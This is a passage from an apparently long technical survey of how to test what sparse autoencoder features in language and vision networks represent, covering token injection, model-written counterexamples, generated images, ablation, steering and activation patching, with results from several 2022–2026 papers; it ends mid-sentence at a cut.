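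The 45–90% range covers only the main 14 of the paper's 22 configurations. The other eight, six with older or different models and two that choose the features by another measure, widen the range to 43–96%. In Google's Gemma 2 models, about half of the features moved, but only 15 of 378 moved by a large amount. So words alone strongly drive most "reasoning features" in some models but not in others.

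Injection results also differ from the token concentration ratio, which measures how much of a feature's activation falls on its top tokens. A feature can have a low ratio because it fires on many different tokens, yet need only one of them to activate. Among the main configurations, layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B on s1K had the lowest average ratio, 0.40, yet 90 of its 100 features responded to injection. Layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B on General Inquiry had the highest, 0.71, but only 64 responded.

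### What a response to injection leaves open

In the four-cell design, injection compares texts that have only the cue with texts that have neither the concept nor the cue, so it doesn't measure the concept's own effect. Injecting "wait" would raise the activation of a feature that responds equally to reasoning and to "wait", but it would also raise the activation of a feature that responds only to "wait".

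Ma and colleagues sent only the features with negligible shifts on to the second stage. For the other 1,036, about three quarters of the total, their experiments show that a few words can raise the feature's activation, but not whether reasoning without those words would raise it too. Some features could plausibly respond to both the words and the reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing features linked to reasoning also badly damaged a model's formal output, and concludes that the same features carry both reasoning and formatting, though suppressing a feature can also do general damage.

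It helps to compare the injected words with real reasoning. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on s1K, Ma and colleagues give activations averaged over the candidate features:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pile excerpts | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Pile excerpts with injected tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning excerpts | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Injection closes 94% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning when measured by the mean, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity, but only 36% when measured by the median. Very large values can dominate the mean, so the median is probably a better guide to the typical case here. Of the main configurations, this one also had the most unmoved features (55 of 100), so injection probably comes closer to matching reasoning in the others.

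The position of the inserted tokens also matters. In the same configuration, putting them at the start of the text was the most effective method for 70% of features. At that point, nothing in the text yet contradicts the suggestion that reasoning will follow. A feature that represented the model's prediction that reasoning is under way might fire on an opening such as "First, I need", then stop firing when the text turns out to be a news story. Because the score is the highest activation on any token, that brief response would count as much as a lasting one. Plotting the feature's activation token by token after the insertion would distinguish the two.

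The comparison also lacks a control for the insertion itself. Three stray tokens make a text odd, and some features may respond to the oddness. Inserting three tokens from the middle of the feature's ranking would show how much of the shift depends on which tokens are inserted.

A negligible shift, however, is weak evidence for the concept. Ma and colleagues call the features that don't shift "context-dependent", but these features may just be detecting a longer phrase. In the one configuration that they document fully, two of the 20 features they examined detected the phrase "First, I need to", which is five tokens long including the comma. The injection stage used phrases of at most three tokens.

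### Having a language model look for counterexamples

In the second stage, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, first reads a feature's top tokens, some reasoning excerpts that strongly activate the feature, and its activation on each token. The model then proposes what the feature detects. Next, it writes five texts that contain no reasoning but fit the proposal and should activate the feature. It also writes five paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning excerpts that keep the meaning but should not activate the feature.

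A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if the feature's activation on it exceeds half its highest activation on the original reasoning excerpts. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum throughout. The model repeats the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it has three of each. It then uses all the evidence to classify the feature as genuine or as a confound.

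Unit 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, one of the "First, I need to" detectors, fired at about the same strength (677) on an excerpt that adds 2 marbles to 7 and on a text about wiping crumbs off a table. It did not fire on a paraphrase of the marble problem that still did the addition but began "Start by noting".

Ma and colleagues ran this search on 248 of the 364 unmoved features, taking at most 20 from each configuration. Gemini classified none of them as genuine and labeled 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also classified none of another 126 features, from the eight additional configurations, as genuine.

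### What the two kinds of counterexample rule out

Together, a false positive and a false negative are much more informative than injection. This is what each simple reading predicts, if the texts are what they should be:

| The feature responds to | Text with only the cue | Paraphrase with only the concept | Can it produce both kinds of counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the concept | silent | fires | no |
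| the cue | fires | silent | yes |
| either one | fires | fires | no |
| the two together | silent | silent | no |
| an even mixture | about half strength | about half strength | no |

The paraphrase limit is strict. If a feature simply adds contributions from the concept and the cue, the paraphrase meets the limit only if the concept contributes no more than 5% of the maximum.

However, many SAE units output zero until their input passes a cutoff, so the contributions of reasoning and the cue don't simply add. Suppose reasoning contributes 1, the cue contributes 2.1, and the unit subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Its value is 2.1 with both, 1.1 with only the cue, and 0 with only reasoning. The text with only the cue reaches 52% of the maximum and the paraphrase reaches 0%, so both count as counterexamples, although reasoning nearly doubles the unit's value when the cue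 is present. Reporting the actual values would reveal such a unit. Unit 4010 isn't one, since it responded as strongly to the table as to the marbles.

### Texts that may not be what they should be

A text counts as a counterexample based only on the feature's activation. The model has instructions to leave out the reasoning or to keep it, but no separate judge checks whether it followed them.

Some of the false positives look a lot like reasoning. In one, someone works out whether a car's tyres need air by finding the recommended pressure on the door label and seeing which tyre looks low. In another, a person hiding from guards plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Ma and colleagues can exclude these texts because they define reasoning features by processes such as logical deduction, but a feature for practical planning should fire on them.

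Paraphrases can go wrong in the opposite way, by removing the concept along with the cue. In one of the original excerpts, the writer works out how to answer a question about the ethics of AI and decides to begin with the training data. One of the accepted false negatives for that feature is a single sentence stating that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. It keeps the subject but leaves out the decision about how to answer, so a feature that represented planning an answer should not activate on it. The marble paraphrase is much better evidence because it keeps every step of the arithmetic.

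To find out why the activation fell, the investigator could put the suspected phrase back into the paraphrase and measure the feature again. If adding "First, I need to" restores the full activation, the drop came from losing that phrase and not from losing any reasoning. If the activation stays low, the paraphrase removed something else that the feature depends on.

Using the same model to propose the explanation, write the tests and give the verdict is also risky. The model described unit 14138 as a detector of a fixed set of words, including "birds", "eggs", "interface" and "tax", and confidently classified it as a confound. A long enough list of words could explain away almost any feature. Predicting the feature's activation on new texts before measuring it would test such a list better.

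### Whether any feature could pass

No real detector is perfect, so nearly any feature would eventually fail if the search ran long enough. The search ends after three counterexamples of each kind. Suppose a genuine reasoning feature is wrong on 10% of the texts that the model writes as possible counterexamples. In ten rounds, the model can write 50 texts of each kind, and the chance of finding at least three counterexamples of each kind is 79%. If the error rate is 5%, the chance is still 21%.

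How quickly the search finds counterexamples is more convincing evidence than its final verdict. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 of them (75%) needed no more than two. To finish by then, at least three out of ten texts of each kind must succeed as counterexamples. A feature with a 10% error rate on each kind would fail that quickly only 0.5% of the time. Most of these features therefore made errors far more often than a good detector would, unless the texts themselves were faulty. Reporting the share of all attempted texts that succeeded would be more informative than reporting that three did. Measuring how often this procedure fails a genuine feature would require planted ground truth.

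Short excerpts could have kept a genuine feature from entering the tests at all. Sixty-four tokens is about 50 words, and a stretch of that length from a long solution may only restate the problem. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that some Pile passages may contain implicit reasoning. Let p be the share of reasoning excerpts that really contain reasoning and q the share of Pile excerpts that do. A feature that takes one fixed value when reasoning is present, and zero otherwise, has

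d = (p − q) / √(½[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]).

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, d is 1.23. In the main configurations, the 100 chosen features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so this feature would be near the top of the list. If p is 0.3 instead, d falls to 0.52, and the feature could easily miss the top 100. A person could estimate p and q in an afternoon by reading a few hundred of the excerpts.

Comparing results from the two reasoning datasets provides another check, because a feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both. For the six Gemma 3 layers tested, the two lists of 100 features had only 11 to 32 in common, so many candidates evidently depend on how a particular dataset is written. Starting from the features in both lists would remove those that depend on the dataset without extra work, though Ma and colleagues found only confounds among the shared features they analysed.

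They draw a fairly narrow conclusion, which covers single SAE features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text, in the models and datasets they studied. They do not claim that SAEs can't represent anything relevant to reasoning. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test, and the experiments support that advice well. The experiments are weaker evidence that no genuine reasoning feature exists, because they never tested 1,152 of the 1,400 main candidates (82%) with a paraphrase, and a genuine feature might not have been among the candidates.

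### A fixed set of tests

A stricter design uses test texts that are written once, without looking at how the feature responds to them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for features that detect kinds of reasoning. A language model writes a new paragraph with the same reasoning relation, topic area and length as the original, but with different people and things and none of the listed cue words or close equivalents. A matching negative text keeps the words that activated the feature but uses them in ordinary content. The features and their cutoffs stay fixed across the original and both new versions, and every method compared scores the same texts.

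These two new versions are the two discordant cells of a factorial design. Nobody selects them for fooling a particular feature, so selection doesn't inflate the error rates, and a good feature can pass. However, a fixed set covers only the cues someone has listed. An adaptive search can find a cue that nobody had considered, as it did with the five-token phrase. The two methods work well in sequence. Researchers can search for the cue with one set of texts, then finalize the explanation and measure error rates on another.

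### Pictures made from a description

Researchers who study image networks often can't insert a cue by typing it, so they generate or edit pictures instead. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced a general way to test a neuron's label like this. A text-to-image model draws, say, 50 pictures from the label, and the investigator compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the neuron's AUROC for telling the generated pictures from the control photographs. The other is the mean activation difference:

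(mean on generated pictures − mean on control photographs) ÷ standard deviation on control photographs.

They checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. In four networks, the correct label had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for a random label. On neurons in a late hidden layer, where the correct labels are unknown, two of the labelling methods they compared usually scored above 0.8. A third, MILAN, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. Its labels include phrases such as "white areas", which an image generator may draw badly, so a low score can result from poor images rather than a wrong label.

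*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) gave the whole investigation to an AI agent called MAIA. The agent can look up the natural images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and revise its hypothesis after each result. Editing is the more useful tool for separating a concept from a cue, because it produces a matched pair of images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor with an editing tool for this purpose. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual features in up to 25 rounds, with instructions to try only one to three prompts or edits at a time.

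Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated images to discard wrong labels. They keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is well above their median. For each neuron, they take the 20 images that activate it most strongly, crop them to the part that activates it, group similar crops and give each group two candidate labels. A label's activation rate is the share of images generated for it that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98, while a label about small round beards had 0.26.

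They report an average activation rate of 86% in the network ResNet-50, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because their method throws out labels with below-average rates and averages the rest. Without that step, the average was 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 58% and still a clear improvement.

### Testing descriptions of monkey neurons

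In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process images, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. Showing a monkey a million pictures isn't feasible, so they used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each recorded neuron's response to any image. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the 15 images that the twin predicted would excite a neuron most, and summarised the captions as a hypothesis. An image generator drew new pictures from the hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

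For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best generated picture had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural images. Lad and colleagues had rotated, resized and shifted the pictures to suit each neuron, which could raise the response to any picture. Random images adjusted the same way passed the threshold for only 8.8% of neurons, so the descriptions do contain information about what excites the neurons. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked about as well in V4 (97.6% against 13.3% for random images) but much worse in V1 (56.6% against 23.5%).

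All of these responses are predictions, since no monkey saw the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues call a direct test an essential next step. They also left out neurons that the twin predicted poorly, which removed almost half of those recorded in V4.

Random images are also an easy comparison. One V4 neuron responds to eyes or something like them. Gemini was instructed to prefer concrete visual terms, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight, to "an eye". The pictures generated for this neuron showed glossy round shapes against organic textures, so a strong response could mean that it detects eyes or only that it detects glossy round shapes. To tell which, researchers would need to test it with a black marble on a table and an eye with no highlight.

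### What an image generator can smuggle in

An image generator adds whatever usually accompanies the thing it draws, so a picture of a submarine will probably include the sea. Suppose that 96% of the generated submarine pictures and 8% of the control photographs contain water. A neuron that detects only water would then have an AUROC of 0.94 for the label "submarine", about as high as the best labels score in the CoSy comparison. Replacing the generated pictures with real photographs wouldn't help, because real submarines are usually in water too.

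The solution is to specify the background separately:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine | A submarine at sea | A submarine in a dry dock |
| No submarine | An empty sea | An empty dry dock |

The generator may fail to produce the unusual combination, and could put a pool of water in the dock or draw a less recognisable submarine. A person or a separate classifier therefore has to check the pictures before the neuron is measured. Pasting the same submarine onto both backgrounds avoids the problem of a badly drawn object, but the pasted edges may themselves be a cue. Edited pictures need a similar check, because an editing model that removes the sea may also change the light on the hull. A placebo edit, such as changing the shape of a cloud, measures how much the neuron responds to editing in general.

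The style of generated pictures is harder to control. They tend to show typical examples from typical angles, and in the networks that Kopf and colleagues tested, they activated the correct output neuron slightly more than real photographs did. If the pictures with the concept are generated and those without it are photographs, this difference in style makes the concept's effect look larger than it is. Generating both sets with the same model removes most of this bias.

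The generator's training data also matter. When Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on aerial images, the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views, and their method's activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. Shared training data can instead make a description look better than it is. Lad and colleagues point out that their captioning model, image generator and V4 digital twin were all trained on data resembling ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that also supplied the images they screened. These models may therefore give matching results for a picture for reasons unrelated to the monkey's neurons. The random images passed through the same twin, so shared bias can't explain the whole gap, but only a test with very different pictures would show whether the descriptions hold more widely.

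Text generators can also introduce unintended cues. For at least three of the features that Ma and colleagues document, the false positives have asterisks, the usual markup for bold type, around the trigger words. If the network read the asterisks, each of those tests changed both the formatting and the vocabulary, and an investigator would need to rerun them without the asterisks to tell which one the feature responded to.

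## Removing or amplifying the feature and watching the output

Unit 4010 from the previous section fires on "First, I need to", whether the text that follows is about adding marbles or wiping a table. The input tests showed this, but not what the network does with the unit's value. Later layers might use it to finish a stock phrase or to start a plan, or they might not use it at all. To find out, an investigator has to change the value and measure how the output changes.

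An SAE unit can respond to one thing and affect another because it has two sets of weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder weights as reading from the activations, which determines when the unit fires, and the decoder weights (the direction d in the SAE's sum) as writing back to them. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many units have encoder weights that match a coherent group of tokens, but almost none have decoder weights that do. In the last layers, the pattern is reversed.

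### Ablation and steering

Let x be the activations at some layer, f the feature's value on this input, and d the direction that the feature adds. F(x) is whatever output the investigator measures, such as the log-probability of a certain next token. Ablation removes the feature's contribution,

x′ = x − f·d,

or replaces it with an average one, x′ = x − (f − f̄)·d, where f̄ is the feature's mean value. Steering adds a chosen amount c of the direction,

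x′ = x + c·d.

In both cases the network continues its computation from x′, and the effect is F(x′) − F(x).

Setting a feature to zero does nothing on inputs where it is already zero, so this kind of ablation tests whether the network needs the feature on the inputs that activate it. Steering works on any input and tests whether the feature can produce a behaviour, but a large c can push the activations far outside their normal range. (Swapping in the value that the feature took on another input avoids this.)

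An SAE reproduces x only approximately, so replacing x with an edited reconstruction also removes everything the SAE failed to reproduce, which can also change the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. The formulas above avoid the problem because they leave the rest of x unchanged.

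Almost any edit does some damage, so the experiment also needs a control edit of similar size. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt defines labels for sets of trigger words, and Gemma 2 2B has to give the right label. On examples the model had answered correctly, removing nine selected units cut accuracy to 18%, while removing nine other units with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Without that comparison, the drop might only have shown that removing any nine units that active would hurt accuracy.

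### An output on which the readings disagree

Removing or amplifying a feature can distinguish between two interpretations of it only if they predict different changes in the measured output. For example, if amplifying a feature makes a model's solutions longer, that can't show whether the feature represents reasoning or the word "wait", because both interpretations predict longer solutions.

In Othello, two players capture each other's black and white discs by trapping them between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves with a legal move, without showing it a board. Non-linear probes could read the colour of the disc on each tile from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then trained linear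 probes to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of its colour.

| Probe | Accuracy, first layer measured | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

On Black's turns, "mine" and "black" pick out the same discs, so nobody could tell the two readings apart from those turns alone. On White's turns they pick out opposite discs. The same holds for interventions. Suppose an investigator pushes the activations along the direction for "mine" at one tile:

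| Player to move | Disc on the tile | If the direction means "black" | If it means "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | becomes black | becomes black |
| White | white | becomes black | stays white |
| White | black | stays black | becomes white |

Changing a disc in Othello changes which moves are legal, so the output to measure is the set of moves the network treats as legal. Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 test cases, each with a target board that differed from the real one at one tile. They counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out for the target board. It averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. If the cases were split evenly between the players, a direction that worked only on Black's turns would have left an average of about 1.4 errors.

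The result makes sense because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The network doesn't need to track colour, even though people use it to describe the board.

But a successful edit doesn't show that the network relies only on the edited feature. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in a layer before the one where the whole board becomes readable. It may have a simpler method for nearly full boards. Editing the board still worked in those positions, with 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and the simpler method.

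### When steering a word detector lengthens the reasoning

Ma and colleagues warn that steering a feature that detects the word "wait" can lengthen a model's reasoning simply by making the model write "wait" more often. This could explain why earlier studies reported that steering "reasoning features" increased the length of a model's reasoning and its confidence.

One check is to forbid the model from writing "wait" while steering the feature. If the extra reasoning disappears, the effect depended on the written word. If it remains, the feature may still be a word detector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of a unit in Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Steering it strongly after "She saw a" made the model write "school school school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. Steering a "wait" detector could likewise make the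 model go back over its work, as it might after "wait", without writing the word.

It is more useful to compare steering with the word itself, and to steer in places where "wait" doesn't usually lead to reasoning. The two readings then predict different results:

| Experiment | If the feature detects "wait" | If it represents reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "wait" in a solution without steering, and compare with steering at the same point | About the same effect | Steering also has effects that the word lacks |
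| Steer after "I'll be late, so please" in a text message | "for me" or "outside" becomes likelier | Checking the times or the route becomes likelier |
| Ablate the feature on "Wait for the bus" | "for" becomes less likely | Little changes |

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study, which barely changed scores on the benchmarks they tried. This is weak evidence either way, because steering a word detector shouldn't improve a model's answers much, and neither should steering a real reasoning feature if the model already reasons as well as it can. Checking whether ablation damages the answers would tell us more.

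### Why observed activations don't determine the effect

Researchers often choose a feature to steer because its activation correlates strongly with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this, although it was the larger edit. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. (They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.)

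The reason is easiest to see with two coordinates, x₁ for the cue and x₂ for the concept, that are equal on every observed text. Here are three networks that give identical outputs on all of those texts:

| Output of the network | Output when x₁ = x₂ = X | Effect of adding 1 to x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | X | +1 |
| x₂ | X | 0 |
| 3x₂ − 2x₁ | X | −2 |

Every correlation, probe coefficient and difference of means is the same for all three, yet the effects of the interventions differ in size and even in sign. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit moves the activations in a direction in which the observed texts never differ, the observations are compatible with any effect, unless one assumes more about how the network responds. This can easily happen. When they grouped their own prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group, almost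 all of a typical steering edit lay outside the range of differences within its group, though more prompts might cover more directions.

With access to the network's weights, the missing information is cheap to get. The gradient ∇F is the list of slopes that says how fast the output changes as each activation changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for a prompt. If Δ is the edit, the quantity that Guo and colleagues want to know is

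α = average of Δ·∇F over prompts,

which is the effect that the edit would have if the output changed along a straight line. They call it the intervention attribution. They compare it with ρ, the change that a linear probe of the output would predict for the same edit, and show that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

- The Stein residual arises when the output doesn't follow a straight line. Suppose a feature takes only the values 0 and 1 and the output is 3x² − 2x³. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the probe finds a slope of 1. But the curve is flat at both values, so a small push does almost nothing.
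- The omitted-variable term arises when the edit changes only part of what normally changes together. In the second network in the table, a probe on x₁ predicts an effect of 1, and the true effect is 0. This is the term that matters most for a concept and its cue.
- The edit–gradient covariance arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the network is most sensitive to it. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on a tenth of prompts and 0 elsewhere, and the output's slope is also 1 on those prompts and 0 elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 0.1 on average, but multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives only 0.01. Steering adds the same amount everywhere, so this term is zero.

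They tested the two predictions on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers, in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For a typical feature in their main selection, the true first-order effect of steering was only 3–5% of what the probe's coefficient implied. For ablations of single features, they checked whether each method predicted if the output would rise or fall:

| Model | Gradient correct | Probe correct |
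|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probe read only the last token, where many of the features never fire, so it often predicted exactly zero. The figures therefore don't mean that probes usually predict the wrong direction. Probes that averaged over all positions picked up more from the other tokens but still overstated the effects in aggregate.

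Gradients also predict the effects of steering only over a limited range. When Guo and colleagues steered by a feature's highest observed value, the gradient nearly always correctly predicted the direction of the effect. When they steered by five times that value, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

Guo and colleagues address the effects of interventions and don't try to establish what a feature means. A gradient can correctly predict that ablating a feature will make "wait" less likely, but that result fits both a reasoning feature and a word detector. The method helps distinguish them when F is an output for which the two interpretations imply different effects, such as the probability of correcting a mistake without using the word "wait". An investigator could then screen hundreds of candidate features with one backward pass per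 prompt and run real interventions on the few that look promising.

### Features that detect one thing and promote another

Arad and colleagues measured how often a unit's trigger matches its effect. For each SAE unit, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. The input score is the share of the unit's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the unit strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and computed the increase in

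(1 − r/V)·p,

where p is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One study gave 100 units from each layer of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Most units did not score high on both. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. One late unit had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it made the model write about a girl with her "hair a mess". Even when both scores were high, steering could produce a neighbouring word, as when a unit for "contact" produced "lenses".

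A unit can have a low input score and still be a word detector. For example, a unit that fires only on "wait" and promotes a comma would score zero, because commas don't activate it. The scores show whether a unit's trigger and effect involve the same words, so they can reveal a mismatch but can't identify a concept.

Choosing units by their output score helps with steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over an earlier benchmark's published SAE results. Part of that improvement comes from their rerun of the benchmark, which gave higher scores even without selection. Compared with that rerun, selection raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

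A similar gap appears at the level of whole SAEs. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and measured how well a language model could describe each one's units and how well those units steered. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. When they kept only the units that most changed the model's next-token confidence, the correlation disappeared.

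### Effects that vary with context and strength

A feature's effect can also change from one prompt to the next. Hoang and colleagues removed the same unit in many contexts and compared the resulting changes across the whole vocabulary. Of the 239 selections of units they studied that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only three had an effect in roughly the same direction each time. Units linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had structured effects more often, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single consistent direction.

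A unit that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a test for a fixed list of promoted words would miss it. Reasoning is probably more like copying than like recalling a fact about Paris, so it makes sense to choose a target for each prompt, such as the correct next step of its argument, and average the effects on those targets. By contrast, a feature that only detects the word "wait" may well promote the same few continuations in every prompt.

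The strength of steering can also change the result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a unit in Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples are disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of sampled answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the unit strongly reduced this to zero, the opposite of what its label suggests. At half that strength, the model dropped the disclaimer and spoke as a contemplative philosopher, though fewer than half of the samples were fully coherent. A unit in Gemma 2 2B showed a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to speaking as "we".

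Some apparent effects of changing a feature are only signs that the intervention has broken the model's text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which standard detectors of loops and abnormal length flagged no breakdown, even though the model was using only a third of its normal variety of words. An investigator should therefore test several intervention strengths, compare each with a random direction that disturbs the activations by the same amount, and read some of the output.

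### Minimal contrasts and interventions on the same features

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, tested units in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 18 linguistic properties, they wrote sentences with the property and two kinds of contrast. Minimal pairs remove only the relevant part, even if that makes the sentence ungrammatical, while counterfactual sentences remove the property but stay grammatical. For the genitive, the minimal pair changed "The roof of the house" to "The roof the house", and the counterfactual sentences used "of" differently, as in "She is afraid of spiders". The counterfactual sentences test whether a unit is responding to the word "of" rather than the genitive, and the genitive unit passed this test perfectly.

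They then set the values of five units to 0 or to 10 and had GPT-4o judge whether the property became weaker or stronger in the model's writing. Random units from the same layer served as a control. Four of the five also appear in the input tests:

| Property | Input score | Strengthened: unit / control | Weakened: unit / control | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 100.0 | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% | 8.3 |
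| Linking verb | 92.4 | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% | 22.9 |
| Simile | 92.2 | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 98.1 | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% | 46.9 |

The intervention score is the harmonic mean of the weakening and strengthening effects after subtracting the control. For politeness, the weakening effect is (44 − 20)/44 = 0.55 and the strengthening effect is (60 − 32)/(100 − 32) = 0.41, so the score is 0.47.

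Jing and colleagues conclude that all five units have clear causal effects, but with about 50 runs per condition, a difference of less than 20 points could easily be chance. By that standard, only politeness changed in both directions, and the past-tense unit didn't clearly change anything despite its perfect input score. The researchers suggest that other units may compensate when one is missing. That would explain why removing one unit has a weak effect, but removing up to four related units at once didn't make the effect much stronger.

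The simile unit also shows how hard it is to choose a good output to measure. Amplifying it on a prompt about winter made the model write "It's an icy haze", which is a metaphor. On a prompt about love, the model wrote "I feel like butterflies are in my stomach", which contains the word "like". Both outputs fit a unit for similes or vivid imagery, and the second also fits a unit for the word "like". Counting similes without "like", such as "as cold as stone", separately from uses of "like" that aren't similes, such as "I'd like a coffee", would distinguish a simile unit from a unit for the word "like".

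### Steering one concept and moving others

If steering a feature changes both the reasoning and the number of "wait"s, the feature still may not represent a mixture of the two. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this caution in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and controlled how strongly pairs of these properties were correlated in the SAEs' training data. They tested the SAEs on the language models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

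Judged by activations, the units looked clean. Most responded to only one property, though each property was spread over many units. Mueller and colleagues then steered the best unit for each value of a property, such as "positive" or "science", and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score is

size of the change in the intended value ÷ total size of the changes in all values of the other properties.

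For one standard type of SAE on Pythia, it averaged 0.30, so the unrelated values together changed about three times as much as the intended one. There are seven to nine unrelated values, so each changed roughly 40% as much as the intended one on average.

This happened even when the correlation in the SAE's training data was only 0.1, and raising it to 0.9 made little difference, so the spillover must have some other source. The language model itself learned from ordinary text, where science writing tends to be neutral and often passive, and its later layers may therefore treat one property as evidence for another. Mueller and colleagues also steered at five times each unit's highest value, the strength at which Guo and colleagues' gradient predictions usually failed. Gentler steering might have caused less spillover.

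Steering two units together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the units didn't interfere with each other. Mueller and colleagues call such units disjoint, and point out that each can still affect several properties. So if steering a feature affects both a concept and its cue, that isn't enough to show that the feature represents a mixture of the two. A feature that represents only reasoning could make a model write "wait" more often because the later layers have learned that reasoning and "wait" go together.

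### When the input and output evidence disagree

In these cases, the most accurate verdict describes the trigger and the effect separately:

| What activates the feature | What changing it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with or without "wait" | Changes the reasoning | Represents reasoning, and the network uses it |
| Reasoning, with or without "wait" | Nothing measurable | Detects reasoning, but its use is unproven |
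| Reasoning, with or without "wait" | Only changes how often "wait" appears | Detects reasoning and promotes the cue |
| The word "wait" | Changes the reasoning | Detects the cue, which the network treats as a prompt to reason |
| The word "wait" | Only changes the words that follow | Represents the cue |

The third verdict is consistent because a feature could both detect a mistake and promote the word "wait" to begin the correction. The second verdict is provisional because other features may compensate or the investigator may have measured the wrong output. The natural next steps are to remove several related features together and to measure a second output.

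People are most likely to get the fourth verdict wrong, because a feature that makes a model reason more looks like a reasoning feature. But every account of representation in the first section requires a feature to carry information about what it represents, and this one carries no information about reasoning beyond whether a word is present. Input tests alone can therefore rule out the concept reading, however strong the steering effects are. The feature may still be useful for making a model check its work, but not for monitoring its reasoning.

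## Swapping a feature's value between matched inputs

Ablation and steering set a feature to a value the investigator picks, such as zero or five times its usual maximum. An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, uses the value the feature took on another real input. It tests both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the output, because a swap can change the output only if the feature differs between the two inputs and later layers use the difference.

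Suppose a feature seems to represent which country a city is in. Language is a plausible rival, because the two usually go together. The test has four steps:

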